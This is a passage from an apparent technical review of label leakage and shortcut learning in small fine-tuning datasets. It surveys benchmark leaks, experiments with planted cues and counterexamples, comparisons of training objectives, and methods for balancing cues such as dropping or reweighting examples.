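| RTE | 277 | 0.487 | 0.500 | 0.435–0.571 |

OpenBookQA shows why AUC is a better measure than accuracy here. The 75% accuracy on this benchmark is what a classifier would get by calling every option incorrect, since three out of four options are incorrect. The AUC of 0.542 shows a real but small leak.

A small sample can hide a leak. RTE's AUC is exactly at chance, but with only 277 texts, shuffled labels gave a standard deviation of 0.046, so RTE would have failed the check only with an AUC of about 0.57 or higher. OpenBookQA's leak is highly significant on 2,000 texts but would have gone undetected at RTE's size. PIQA's leak is statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.021, but an AUC of 0.509 would hardly help any model. Checks should therefore report an interval for the AUC as well as a pass or fail.

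Answer length accounts for almost all of the leak in HaluEval QA, a benchmark for detecting made-up answers. Hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and accurate ones 2.3, and the AUC falls to 0.544 without the length and vocabulary features. HaluBench, a later benchmark, inherits the leak because it takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA with their original labels. On those examples, the six features reach an AUC of 0.971. The leak in MedHallu, a medical benchmark, is more mixed, since length alone gives an AUC of only 0.710.

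Both benchmarks pair a reference answer with a false one that a language model wrote. The label therefore records who wrote the text as well as whether it is true, and authorship is much easier to detect. A small dataset will probably have the same leak if its wrong answers come from a model and its right answers come from somewhere else.

### When the label records the source

In a widely used corpus of fake and real news, the "subject" field alone reveals the label. The corpus combines 21,417 genuine articles, all from Reuters, with 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The genuine articles carry two subject values and the fake ones carry six others. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, trained a classifier on only this field. It scored a perfect F1 of 1.000, meaning that it identified every fake article and mislabelled no genuine ones.

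Verma then removed the metadata, the name "Reuters" and the duplicate articles. The name had appeared in 99.2% of genuine articles and 0.04% of fake ones, and 19% of the test articles in an ordinary split were exact copies of training articles. F1 fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814, and it was still 0.926 after Verma also deleted the 1,000 words with the largest weights. The classifier was relying on house style, such as Reuters' habit of attributing statements with "said" and the image credits common on websites, which deleting a list of words cannot remove.

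The classifier needed little data to learn this shortcut. With 543 labelled articles, it reached an F1 of 0.933. With 135, it reached 0.680, not much better than the 0.63 it would get by labelling every article fake. So the source became easy to detect somewhere between 135 and 543 examples, a typical size for a small fine-tuning set.

A larger model generalized less well. Verma trained on some subjects and tested on others, and the fine-tuned language model DistilBERT scored 0.9995 on validation articles from the training subjects but 0.26 on articles from the new ones. Part of this drop comes from a badly placed threshold, since fake articles were much rarer in the new test set, but DistilBERT also ranked the articles less well than the simple linear classifier did. Splitting by date, a common way to make a test more realistic, would not have revealed the problem. It barely lowered either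 model's score, because house style hardly changed over the period.

Finally, Verma tested the models on LIAR, a set of short political statements rated by fact-checkers. AUCs fell to between 0.54 and 0.57, and no model did better than labeling every statement real. The results give no sign that the models had learned to judge truth, but they can't show how much of the drop is due to source alone, because the format also changed, from articles averaging about 415 words to statements averaging 18.

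Medical image files can leak the source of the image. Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026), in *Label leakage through file headers*, checked six public mammography datasets. One check used only the image's width, height, megapixels and aspect ratio. On KAU-BCMD, a Saudi dataset, these separated normal scans from suspicious ones with an AUC of 1.000 in one copy and 0.979 in another, because no image size occurred in both classes. Resizing every image to the same dimensions removes that cue, but four summary measures of texture, such as sharpness and contrast, still gave an AUC of 0.847.

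For a second dataset, the Chinese CMMD, Toufah and colleagues had decided in advance to stop and investigate if any check exceeded an AUC of 0.60. CMMD failed on texture, and they found that the patient identifier's prefix, which marks one of two sub-collections, predicted malignancy with an AUC of 0.775. They restricted the data to the first sub-collection, which then passed on image size (0.500) and texture (0.581). Afterwards they checked the serial number in the patient identifier, which predicted malignancy with an AUC of 0.993.

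This last result means that benign and malignant cases fall in different parts of the numbering. An image model is not given the serial number, so the result does not prove that the model could use a shortcut, but anything that changed as the numbers increased, such as the scanner or the export software, could become a cue. A text dataset has the equivalent problem if its first hundred rows are positive and the rest negative, perhaps because two people wrote them in different weeks.

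The threshold of 0.60 suits large datasets better than small ones. Toufah and colleagues justify it partly by the small variation between repeated splits, a standard deviation of at most 0.022 in checks with near-chance results. But repeated splits reuse the same patients, so they understate how much the result would vary with new ones. With 200 answers, the AUC has a standard deviation of at least 0.04 from chance, and a leak with a true AUC of 0.60 would go undetected about half the time.

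The choice of statistic can also change the result. A third dataset, CBIS-DDSM, exceeded the threshold with a mean of 0.654 over 20 splits but stayed below it on its official splits. Toufah and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the mean after seeing the results.

### Text written after the outcome

Models that predict court decisions are meant to forecast a case before the ruling, but researchers can rarely get the documents that exist at that stage. They train on the published judgment instead, which is written after the case is decided and can reveal the outcome. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria et al., 2026) studied 33,158 claims from 13,253 UK Employment Tribunal decisions. Its models received a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts, and predicted whether the claimant would win, lose or get some other result. Language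 models had extracted both texts from the judgment, using a prompt for the summaries that was designed to leave out the outcome.

Automatic summaries are now a common way to prepare training text, but a summariser whose input includes the answer can leave traces of it in the summary, even when instructed not to. Legal experts read 1,128 test claims from one such dataset and marked 289 of them, about a quarter, as containing language that revealed the result. Most models did better on these claims than on the rest.

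To measure the effect, Watson and colleagues had a language model review the 5,000 three-word phrases that their best simple classifier used, and it marked 200 as revealing the outcome. They ran three experiments with these phrases and scored each by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes.

| Condition | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All phrases | 62.3 |
| Only the 200 marked phrases | 56.1 |
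| Trained on all, marked phrases removed at test | 60.9 |
| Marked phrases removed before training | 61.6 |

A classifier that saw only 4% of the phrases came within about six points of the full one. It also beat legal experts, who scored about 51 after reading the same summaries. Watson and colleagues take this as evidence that the models exploit leakage. The other two rows point to a weaker conclusion, that the phrases are enough for a fairly good prediction but the classifier does nearly as well without them. Removing the marked phrases lowered accuracy by less than 1.5 points. These losses may be partly or wholly noise, because an accuracy near 62% on 1,128 claims has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

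The list itself is also doubtful. Two legal reviewers judged a sample of 30 phrases and agreed on 73% of them. The language model agreed with one reviewer on 67% and with the other on 53%, which is close to the 50% expected from a coin toss. One marked phrase with a large weight, "unauthorised deduction from", looks like part of the name of a type of claim, which an employee makes before any ruling. If claims of that type succeed more often, the phrase is legitimate evidence, and the score of 56.1 partly reflects it.

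### Searching for cues that nobody has listed

Every cue named so far was one that someone already suspected. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for cues. It gives a language model batches of training examples without their labels and asks the model to propose surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. A pattern might test whether the hypothesis contains "never" or has fewer than six words. Because the patterns are programs, a computer can run them on the whole dataset and find exactly which examples match each one.

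UNMASK filters patterns statistically in two stages. It first tests every pattern against every label on one part of the data, correcting for the number of tests. A pattern that passes must also have a large enough odds ratio, which compares the odds of the label with and without the pattern. The pattern must then pass again on the other part of the data, which removes most of the accidental associations that testing many patterns inevitably produces.

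UNMASK then tests whether a trained model actually uses the pattern. One language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label, a second checks the rewrites, and UNMASK measures how far the classifier's prediction moves. On MultiNLI, a larger relative of SNLI, the filter kept ten patterns, including negation in the hypothesis and word overlap between the two sentences. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining, on six. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, had an odds ratio of 10, but neither model used it. Checking the dataset alone therefore cannot show whether a given model uses a leak.

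Searching with programs also finds cues that counting single words misses. On CivilComments, the ten words most associated with the label were all insults, while UNMASK's patterns identified six of the eight demographic groups whose mention is the known cue in that dataset. On RewardBench2, a set of preferred and rejected chatbot replies, UNMASK found that length and formatting were associated with rejection in one subset and that apologetic refusals were associated with the label in another. No model was tested for reliance on these RewardBench2 cues.

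UNMASK's rewrites can change more than the target pattern, and they remove patterns that occur together all at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each pattern. On film reviews, UNMASK found that the classifier relied on none of the sentiment words tested. Ravuru and Srivastava count this as a success, because those words express what the label measures. But a rewrite that keeps the sentiment must express it another way, so the prediction would stay the same even if the classifier reacted only to sentiment words.

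The method also needs more data than a small fine-tuning set offers. Ravuru and Srivastava searched 5,000 examples. Even with all 200 answers, negation is not significant after correcting for 1,000 cues, and splitting the answers in two for the second stage would weaken the test further. With a set that small, a language model is more useful for suggesting cues, and the researcher can then pick a few to test.

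It is hard to know when such a search is complete. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) face a similar problem in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, where they use language models to propose features that predict which texts people favour. They borrow a method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations. If 10 of the last 100 proposals were new, the next one has about a 10% chance of being new. The same count would work for surface cues, but only for those the language model can propose. UNMASK can similarly miss topic and general style, which are hard to write as a short program, and the fake-news corpus leaked mainly through style.

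### How a check can mislead in either direction

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, warn that a partial-input baseline can fail on data that still contain a shortcut, because some cues appear only in the full input. Suppose a dataset has 100 questions that begin "Is it true that" and 100 that begin "What happens if", each with one correct and one incorrect answer. In the first group, every correct answer is negated and every incorrect one is plain, and in the second group the pattern is reversed.

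Half of the negated answers and half of the plain answers are then correct, so negation doesn't help a classifier trained only on the answers. A classifier trained only on the questions does no better than chance. But a model given both can score 100% without judging any facts, by combining how the question opens with whether the answer contains a negation.

In MultiNLI, the label is more often "entails" when the hypothesis reuses the words of the premise. Ravuru and Srivastava found three versions of this cue. No hypothesis-only baseline could detect any of them, because overlap depends on both sentences. To detect such cues, a leakage check needs some features computed from the whole input, such as the share of words that the question and answer have in common, and a classifier that can combine them.

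A leakage check can also mislead when it succeeds in predicting labels from form. TruthfulQA asks about misconceptions, and the accurate reply to a misconception is often a denial. When a question asks what happens if someone breaks a harmless superstition, "Nothing happens" is correct because of what it means. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that answers in a general test of truthfulness should still not be so predictable from form. Their argument is stronger for training data than for a benchmark. A model that denies misconceptions is behaving as it should, but a classifier trained on these answers may learn that denials are true and then fail on a text that denies something correct.

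The 83% that Chandak and colleagues obtained without the question is even harder to interpret. Many of TruthfulQA's answers are complete statements, such as that watermelon seeds pass through the digestive system, which a language model can identify as true without the question. The score therefore reflects both surface cues and knowledge. The six-feature classifier has no such knowledge, so its 68.9%, though lower, is better evidence of a surface leak. Similarly, the texture of a mammogram partly reflects breast density, which is medically linked to cancer, so the texture check is less conclusive than the one on image size.

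Spangher and colleagues use three tests to separate spurious features from real ones. They check whether a feature stands in for something outside the text, such as the time of day someone posted it, and whether it predicts the label only through another feature, as when first-person writing does well because a popular genre uses it. They also ask a language model whether the feature is a plausible mark of quality, which takes the same kind of judgment that split the reviewers of the tribunal phrases. For a fine-tuning set, whether to remove a feature depends on where the researcher will use the classifier. The link between negation and truth may still hold if the classifier will only judge replies to misconceptions. She has no reason to expect that link in ordinary statements, so negation is a cue to remove if the classifier will judge those.

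## Experiments with planted cues

A leakage check can show that a cue predicts the label, but not how heavily a model will rely on the cue or how many counterexamples would prevent this. Researchers can study both by planting the cue themselves. They decide how often it agrees with the label, train a model on the resulting data, and test the model on examples where the cue and the intended feature point to different labels.

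For example, a researcher could reword the 200 answers so that 95 of the 100 correct ones contain a negation and 95 of the 100 incorrect ones do not. Negation then agrees with the label 95% of the time, and the dataset has ten counterexamples. She could make versions with 75% and 50% agreement from the same answers, train a model on each of the three versions, and compare the models' scores on a reversed test set. The answers make the same claims in every version, so a large difference in scores has to come from the cue.

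At 100% agreement, the dataset has no counterexamples, as with the stars and moons. The test then shows which feature the model follows when both fit the data equally well.

### Which feature a model follows

Experiments in 2026 tested 37 features of text against each other, using training data in which both features in a pair always matched the label. Some were surface features, such as capital letters, hedging or a single planted word, and others were about content, such as lying, sycophancy and harmful advice. In one pairing, the first class consisted of Spanish passages containing code and the second of English prose. When the trained classifier was given Spanish prose and English code, it sorted them by language, not by whether they contained code.

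The 37 features make 666 pairs, and the researchers could build passages for 663 of them. They trained on each pair in both directions (Spanish code against English prose, then English code against Spanish prose), which gives 1,326 contests. In the main experiments, they fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight language model, and trained linear probes on its activations. One language model wrote the passages and another checked that each had the right features. The write-up does not give the number of training passages per contest.

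The researchers measured each result in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two classes. Log-odds of 5 mean odds of about 150 to 1. The margin of a contest is the average log-odds in favour of feature A over feature B on the passages where they conflict. They then gave each feature a single rating s, chosen so that

margin(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B)

This works like the Elo ratings of chess players. If language had a rating of 12 and code a rating of 4, the expected margin would be 8 in favour of language. To test the ratings, the researchers refitted them without one pair and predicted that pair's winner. The predictions were correct for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. So one number per feature is nearly enough to predict which of two features a classifier will follow, even for an untested pair.

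Features that affect a whole passage, such as its language or the replacement of letters with digits, had some of the highest ratings. Lying, sycophancy, harmful advice and references to being an AI had some of the lowest. In one classifier's training data, the lying passages had an emotional tone and the accurate ones had a neutral tone. When given a neutral passage in which every sentence was false, including a claim that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides, the classifier assigned it to the unemotional, accurate class with odds of about 270 to 1.

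For probes, the ratings have a simple explanation. Suppose that each feature adds a fixed vector to the average activation of a passage, u for the cue and v for the intended feature. The two training classes then differ by u + v, and a strongly regularised linear probe points roughly in that direction. A passage with the cue but not the intended feature lies (u − v)/2 away from the midpoint between the classes, so its score is

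(u − v)·(u + v)/2 = (|u|² − |v|²)/2

The probe therefore follows whichever feature moves the activations farther. If the cue moves them by 3 units and the intended feature by 1, the score is 4 in favour of the cue. The worked example with scales of 3 and 1 failed on its counterexample for the same reason. In the experiments, the probe ratings closely matched the measured size of these movements.

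The activation at the final token, where the model is about to answer, predicted the fine-tuning ratings better than the average activation did, with rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.63. Short fixed marks, such as one planted word or a random string, influenced fine-tuned models far more than their small effect on the average activation would suggest. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning can direct attention to a mark that occurs only once. A probe that averages over the whole passage dilutes such a mark. A dataset that seems safe for an averaged probe may therefore be unsafe for fine-tuning if, say, every positive example ends with the same signature.

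Naming the intended feature in the prompt also affected the two methods differently. One such prompt was an instruction to classify passages by how many specific figures they contained and ignore everything else. Compared with a neutral prompt, naming the feature moved fine-tuned models towards it in the large majority of conditions, and on a 27-billion-parameter model this worked even when the named feature was lying. Averaged probes hardly moved, even though the instruction came before the passage. The instruction changed the model's answer but not its representation of the text, and the probe uses only the representation. Making the weaker feature more blatant, for instance by making every sentence a lie, similarly moved fine-tuned models by 3.7 on average and probes by only 0.22. For comparison, clear contests had margins of 5 to 20 or more.

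A single rating per feature leaves some results unexplained. When hedged text was paired with sadness and confident text with happiness, the fine-tuned model learned mood, but when the pairing was reversed, it learned confidence. The researchers could not find out why. When two features had similar ratings, about 40% of fine-tuning runs learned neither and gave nearly every passage the same label. The order of the ratings was still similar on four other models, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning.

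The researchers say that people designed the experiments and wrote them up, but AI agents did most of the rest, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. They think at least one of their conclusions is more likely than not to be wrong, though they give their overall account about an 80% chance of being right. They worry most about the machine-written passages, which they only spot-checked. Errors there could matter a lot for lying, which would look weaker than it is if some of the supposed lies were ambiguous.

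Older work also found that models consistently prefer some shortcuts to others. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) trained BERT and RoBERTa, which are small by current standards, on reading-comprehension questions that several shortcuts could all solve. They then tested the models on questions that only one of the shortcuts could solve. For questions answered with a phrase from the passage, each training set had more than a thousand examples, and the models mostly learned to look for the answer in the first sentence rather than match words from the question or find a phrase of the right type, such as a date. On multiple-choice questions, they relied more on a single word associated with correct options than on the overlap between option and passage. Early in training, the order for multiple-choice questions was reversed,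 perhaps because a model can detect overlap from the start but needs many examples to learn that a particular word matters.

### How many counterexamples it takes

Real datasets rarely have a cue with no exceptions. The 200 answers, for example, contain 70 counterexamples for negation. In the 37-feature experiments, adding counterexamples moved both fine-tuned models and probes towards the intended feature, and the effect depended on the number of counterexamples rather than their share of the data. If that holds generally, a small dataset needs a larger share of counterexamples than a large one, since ten are 5% of 200 examples but 0.5% of 2,000.

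The researchers also tried adding one group of counterexamples. If the label was meant to record truth and the training data contained true Spanish passages and false English ones, they would add true English passages and test on false Spanish ones. Adding the group moved nearly every contest towards the intended feature, by 10 to 20 in log-odds, and the classifier got the remaining group right in 69% of cases. It generally failed when the cue's rating exceeded the intended feature's by more than about 12.7, mostly with lying and similar features. Even with the extra group, every Spanish passage in training is true, so language still helps predict the label.

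Shinoda and colleagues varied the share of counterexamples in training sets of fixed size, 5,000 questions from SQuAD (answers taken from a passage) and 4,000 from RACE (multiple choice). They looked for the share at which a model did equally well on questions where the shortcut works and where it fails. The easier a shortcut was to learn, the smaller this share was. They measured ease of learning by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels using a model that trains on them as they are sent. For BERT on RACE, the telltale word required about 0.5 kilobits and word overlap 4.2. For shortcuts that were harder to learn, changing the share of counterexamples was not enough.

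That seems to contradict the 37-feature experiments, where the strongest cues were the hardest to displace. The test questions may explain this. Shinoda and colleagues selected existing questions instead of editing them, so the questions on which a shortcut fails may also be harder for other reasons. For example, "When did it happen?" is harder to answer from a passage with three dates than from a passage with one, whatever the model learned in training. Even a model that uses no shortcut may therefore be unable to score equally on both kinds of question.

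Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, avoid most of this problem by editing only the cue. They fine-tuned six instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on two tasks. In the first, the model judges whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, and the cue is a final sentence such as "I think this solution is incorrect". The training set has 3,500 solutions, one correct and one incorrect for each of 1,750 problems. In the second, the model decides whether a short biography describes an attorney or a paralegal, and the cue is the person's gender. This training set has 2,000 biographies, some edited by a language model to change the gender.

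The table gives the average AUC on reversed test sets for the six models when fine-tuned to predict only the label. When the cue agrees with the label in 95% of training examples, it indicates the wrong label in 95% of test examples. The counterexample counts are calculated from the training set sizes.

| Task | Agreement in training | Counterexamples in training | AUC on reversed test | AUC with warranted use of the cue | AUC after balanced training |
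|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 50% | 1,750 | 0.783 | 0.79 | 0.788 |
| Maths | 75% | 875 | 0.585 | 0.52 | 0.790 |
| Maths | 95% | 175 | 0.077 | 0.08 | 0.791 |
| Biographies | 50% | 1,000 | 0.950 | 0.95 | 0.950 |
| Biographies | 75% | 500 | 0.837 | 0.88 | 0.947 |
| Biographies | 95% | 100 | 0.378 | 0.46 | 0.945 |

The models ranked nearly every incorrect solution above the correct ones when 175 of the 3,500 solutions were counterexamples, but they still did fairly well when 500 of the 2,000 biographies were. The number of counterexamples alone doesn't explain the difference, since even 875 counterexamples were not enough in the maths task. Maths solutions were harder for the models to judge than occupations, as the balanced scores show, so the cue was more useful in the maths task.

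The fifth column gives a rough estimate of how a classifier would score if it gave the cue exactly the weight the training data justify. At 95% agreement, that weight is log(0.95/0.05), or 2.9 in log-odds. The estimate assumes that the evidence in the text is normally distributed within each class and as informative as it is for the model trained on balanced data. The maths results are close to these values, so the collapse there is about what this weighting would produce. The models used gender somewhat more than the data justify. The maximum-margin explanation, in which training favours a cue that adds nothing to the prediction, can therefore account for only a limited part of the results.

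Balanced training kept the AUC almost constant across test sets, but it lowered scores on data that resembled the biased training set. When opinions agreed with the labels 95% of the time in both training and test data, the models reached an AUC of 0.964 on maths, compared with 0.786 for the balanced models on the same test data. An ordinary held-out split would have the same bias as the training set, so a researcher who relied on it would wrongly choose the model trained on biased data.

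The maths models also relied on the stated opinion before any fine-tuning, with an AUC of 0.948 when the opinions mostly agreed with the labels and 0.113 when the pattern was reversed. Fine-tuning on balanced data therefore removed their existing reliance on it. This took six passes over 3,500 examples, so the same result can't be assumed for a dataset of 200.

Matton and colleagues' own method keeps the biased model and, at test time, replaces the cue with each of its possible values and averages the predictions. At 95% agreement, this brought the AUC on biographies to 0.945, the same as balanced training, but only to 0.676 on maths, where balanced training reached 0.791. Apparently, the models trained on biased biographies had still learned to recognise the occupations, while those trained on biased maths had learned less about judging solutions. The method works only if the user knows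 about the cue and can edit it. All the fine-tuning results come from a single training run per setting, though averaging over six models reduces the effect of chance.

Another way to weaken a cue is to leave it out of some examples. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B on 2,000 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Singh put negative sentences in capitals and positive ones in lower case in a chosen share of the data, and left the rest unchanged. The cue matches the label wherever it occurs, so the data contain no counterexamples.

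Accuracy on unchanged sentences fell steeply only when very few of them remained in training. Llama's accuracy gap between test sentences with and without the cue was 14.4 points with 200 unchanged training sentences, 17.8 points with 100, and 51 points with 20. With 20, its accuracy on unchanged sentences had fallen from 93.2% to 49.0%, which is no better than guessing, and Gemma's had fallen from 91.8% to 60.2%.

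Singh also trained on 10,000 sentences with the cue in 99% of them, which leaves 100 unchanged sentences instead of 20. Llama's accuracy on unchanged sentences rose from 49.0% to 69.6%, but Gemma's stayed almost the same, at 61.2%. If only the number of unchanged training sentences mattered, both should have improved. Each result comes from one random seed, so the difference between the models could be due to chance.

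### Whether the training method matters

Matton and colleagues compared training on the label alone with training on every token, in which the model also learns to predict the text of the problem or biography. Training on every token did not consistently protect against cues. On the reversed test sets at 95% agreement, it gave a lower AUC than label-only training on both maths (0.062 vs. 0.077) and biographies (0.271 vs. 0.378). At 75% agreement, its AUC was lower on maths (0.380 vs. 0.585) but slightly higher on biographies (0.878 vs. 0.837).

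This comparison is related to a broader one between discriminative classifiers, which predict the label from the text, and generative classifiers, which choose the label under which the text is most probable. It doesn't settle the broader comparison, because Matton and colleagues' models predict the label after reading the text, even when they have also learned to predict the text.

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared three objectives for training models that write answers. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the better of two answers, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains it on single answers marked as good or bad. Shuieh and colleagues used each objective to train Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion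 parameters on nine datasets, with the planted pattern in either 10% or 90% of the examples. They do not state how large the datasets were. The table shows the three models' average accuracy on four of the datasets, at 10% and then at 90%.

| Planted pattern | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: good answers contain an irrelevant word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Documents: good answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
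| Documents: answers come late in the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Documents: the good answer is always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |

In Shuieh and colleagues' experiments, the method with the best overall score depended on the task, as they conclude. DPO and KTO were stronger in maths, and supervised fine-tuning was stronger on questions about documents. The effect of the cue, however, is the change in score as the cue goes from 10% to 90%. For irrelevant words and dates, scores changed by at most 2.4 points with any method, and often rose. Two other patterns lowered scores substantially, most of all with supervised fine-tuning.

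The preference methods may have seemed more robust because they trained the models less. Supervised fine-tuning ran for three passes over the data with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, while DPO and KTO ran for one pass with rates of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁶. A model that changes less will learn less of everything, including the cues. The tests were also not reversed. A model that has learned to add needless dates can still give a correct answer, so measuring accuracy would not detect this habit.

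The 37-feature experiments suggest that the training objective has little effect on which feature wins. In an earlier round with 21 features, the researchers trained models to behave differently on two classes of text, for example cheerfully on one and gloomily on the other. DPO and supervised fine-tuning produced the same winner on the clear-cut pairs they ran with both.

Singh instead adds a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning. During training, one probe learns to predict the label from the model's activations and another the cue. Singh calls the label and the cue entangled when the two probes point in similar directions, as measured by the absolute cosine of the angle between them (0 if perpendicular, 1 if parallel). The penalty discourages this alignment.

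With 10,000 training examples and a cue rate of 99%, the penalty raised accuracy on unchanged sentences from 69.6% to 79.6% for Llama and from 61.2% to 71.2% for Gemma. Singh also tested word overlap as a cue in MultiNLI, where the penalty raised accuracy on balanced data from 80.2% to 90.2% and from 81.3% to 91.3%. All four gains are exactly 10.0 points, which is a strange coincidence for separate training runs. Singh used only one seed, so it is unclear how much the gains would vary, and the method needs replication before anyone relies on it.

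Singh also proposes entanglement as a warning sign, since it was high for capital letters (0.28 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma) and almost zero for a prefix such as "Speaker 1:" that also indicated the label. The probes could easily detect the prefix, but Singh reports that it did less harm. This holds for Gemma, which had 84.2% accuracy on unchanged sentences at a cue rate of 99%. But for Llama, the prefix produced a 30-point gap, twice the gap for word overlap. Low entanglement evidently does not show that a cue is harmless. Testing on examples without the cue is more direct and no harder to do.

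### When a more reliable cue helped

In the experiments so far, a cue that agreed with the label more often generally did more harm. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found the opposite in small transformers trained from scratch. Each input is a list of five whole numbers from 0 to 19, the label is whether their sum is odd or even, and the cue is whether the largest number is odd or even. They trained on 16,384 lists and tested on 2,048 lists in which the cue was always wrong. They tested each run every 100 passes over the data and counted it as a success if it got all 2,048 lists right in any test. Each figure in the table is the share of 30 runs that succeeded.

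| Model | Cue agrees 50% | Cue agrees 70% | Cue agrees 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

A more reliable cue hurt or made little difference with one layer, but it helped a great deal with two layers, where the larger model never succeeded on balanced data. Chou and Hoang got the same result for two-layer models when the cue was the first number in the list instead of the largest. They also tried a label with three values, the remainder when the sum is divided by three. A cue unrelated to this label agrees with it a third of the time. With the first number as the cue, the larger model succeeded in 0% of runs when the cue agreed a third of the time, 90% when it agreed half of the time, and 93% when it agreed only 15% of the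 time. The cue apparently helped because it carried some information about the label, whether it agreed more or less often than chance.

They suggest this happens because the model must first learn the cue thoroughly. The examples that follow the cue then contribute almost no gradient, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof, so the counterexamples dominate. At 90% agreement, the counterexamples produced about 17 times as much gradient as the other examples in the larger two-layer model. A model with enough capacity can use this signal to learn the true rule, while a one-layer model lacks the capacity for both and keeps relying on the cue. On balanced data, the examples for and against the cue contribute equally, so this signal doesn't build up.

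The evidence for this account is correlational, as Chou and Hoang acknowledge. LaBonte and Muthukumar's result is much less hopeful, since their network stays wrong on nearly all counterexamples. The integer task also allows another explanation. The largest number is one of the five that make up the sum, so a model that learns whether that number is odd or even has already learned part of the true rule. A model that learns to detect negation, however, has made no progress towards judging truth.

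At 50% agreement, the larger two-layer model did not pick up the cue, so balancing worked as intended. It failed because it never learned to add up the numbers and tell whether the sum was odd or even. This rule is hard to learn by gradual improvement because knowing only some of the numbers doesn't help predict the answer. When Chou and Hoang made the task easier by using numbers from 0 to 10, the same model succeeded in all ten runs on balanced data. A pretrained language model is usually closer to this easier case. The models in Matton and colleagues' experiments learned both tasks from balanced data, and did far worse on reversed data after training at 95% agreement.

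Several other details make the result hard to apply to fine-tuning. The models trained for 15,000 passes over the data, while the language-model experiments above typically used three to six. Success was often temporary. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 runs of the larger two-layer model reached a perfect score at 90% agreement, but 15 of them later fell back to relying on the cue. A researcher would need a reversed test set to know when to stop training. The advantage of two layers also disappeared in one of the three-valued tasks, where a one-layer model had the highest success rate, at 50%.

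Chou and Hoang did not test any method of removing cues, such as deleting or reweighting examples, and they present their work as a finding about small synthetic models. It does show that balancing can fail in a way that a test for the cue would miss. If the intended feature is too hard to learn from the remaining examples, a model trained on the balanced dataset uses neither the cue nor the feature. A researcher who balances a few hundred examples should therefore check both that the model no longer follows the cue and that it still beats chance on the balanced data.

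## How marginal balancing works and what it guarantees

In marginal balancing, the researcher lists the surface cues she suspects, measures how strongly each is associated with the label, changes the data until the label distribution is the same at every value of each cue, and checks again. The final check has to cover every listed cue, because equalising one can disturb another, and it should include a classifier that can combine cues.

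A dataset builder can balance a two-valued cue such as negation exactly. To balance a cue measured on a scale, such as length, she first has to divide it into bands, and wide bands can hide an association between the cue and the label. If correct answers in the "long" band average 30 words and incorrect ones average 20, a model can still use length even when the band contains equal numbers of each. Narrower bands help, and so does pairing each correct answer with an incorrect one of similar length.

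It is also risky to stop as soon as the association is no longer statistically significant. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, predicted people's gender from brain scans and treated brain size as the cue. They dropped people from the sample until the correlation between brain size and gender had a p-value above 0.1. A correlation of exactly zero is practically impossible with a continuous cue, but this criterion is loose in a small dataset. If a cue appeared in 70 of 140 answers, 39 of them correct and 31 incorrect, it would meet the criterion, and a model that followed the cue would score 56%.

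### Four ways to equalise

The simplest method is to drop examples. Among the 200 answers, 90 are negated, of which 60 are correct and 30 are incorrect. The researcher drops 30 of the correct ones at random. Of the 110 plain answers, 40 are correct and 70 are incorrect, so she drops 30 of the incorrect ones at random. That leaves 140 answers, with 30 negated and 40 plain in each class.

Reweighting keeps all 200 and changes how much each one counts in the training loss. An example with label y and cue value c gets the weight

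w = P(y) / P(y | c)

This equals P(y)P(c)/P(y, c), the share of such examples expected if label and cue were independent, divided by their actual share. The formula is well known in fairness research, where the cue is an attribute such as gender. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) attributes it to Kamiran and Calders.

| Answers | Number | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated, correct | 60 | 0.75 | 45 |
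| Negated, incorrect | 30 | 1.50 | 45 |
| Plain, correct | 40 | 1.38 | 55 |
| Plain, incorrect | 70 | 0.79 | 55 |

Unequal weights make estimates noisier. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which here is 200²/220, or about 182. A weighted average over the 200 answers is about as precise as an unweighted average over 182.

On this measure, reweighting wastes much less data than dropping examples. But Sagawa and colleagues found that weights may do little for a model large enough to fit every training example, while dropping examples still works. Reweighting therefore suits a strongly regularised probe better than a fine-tuned language model.

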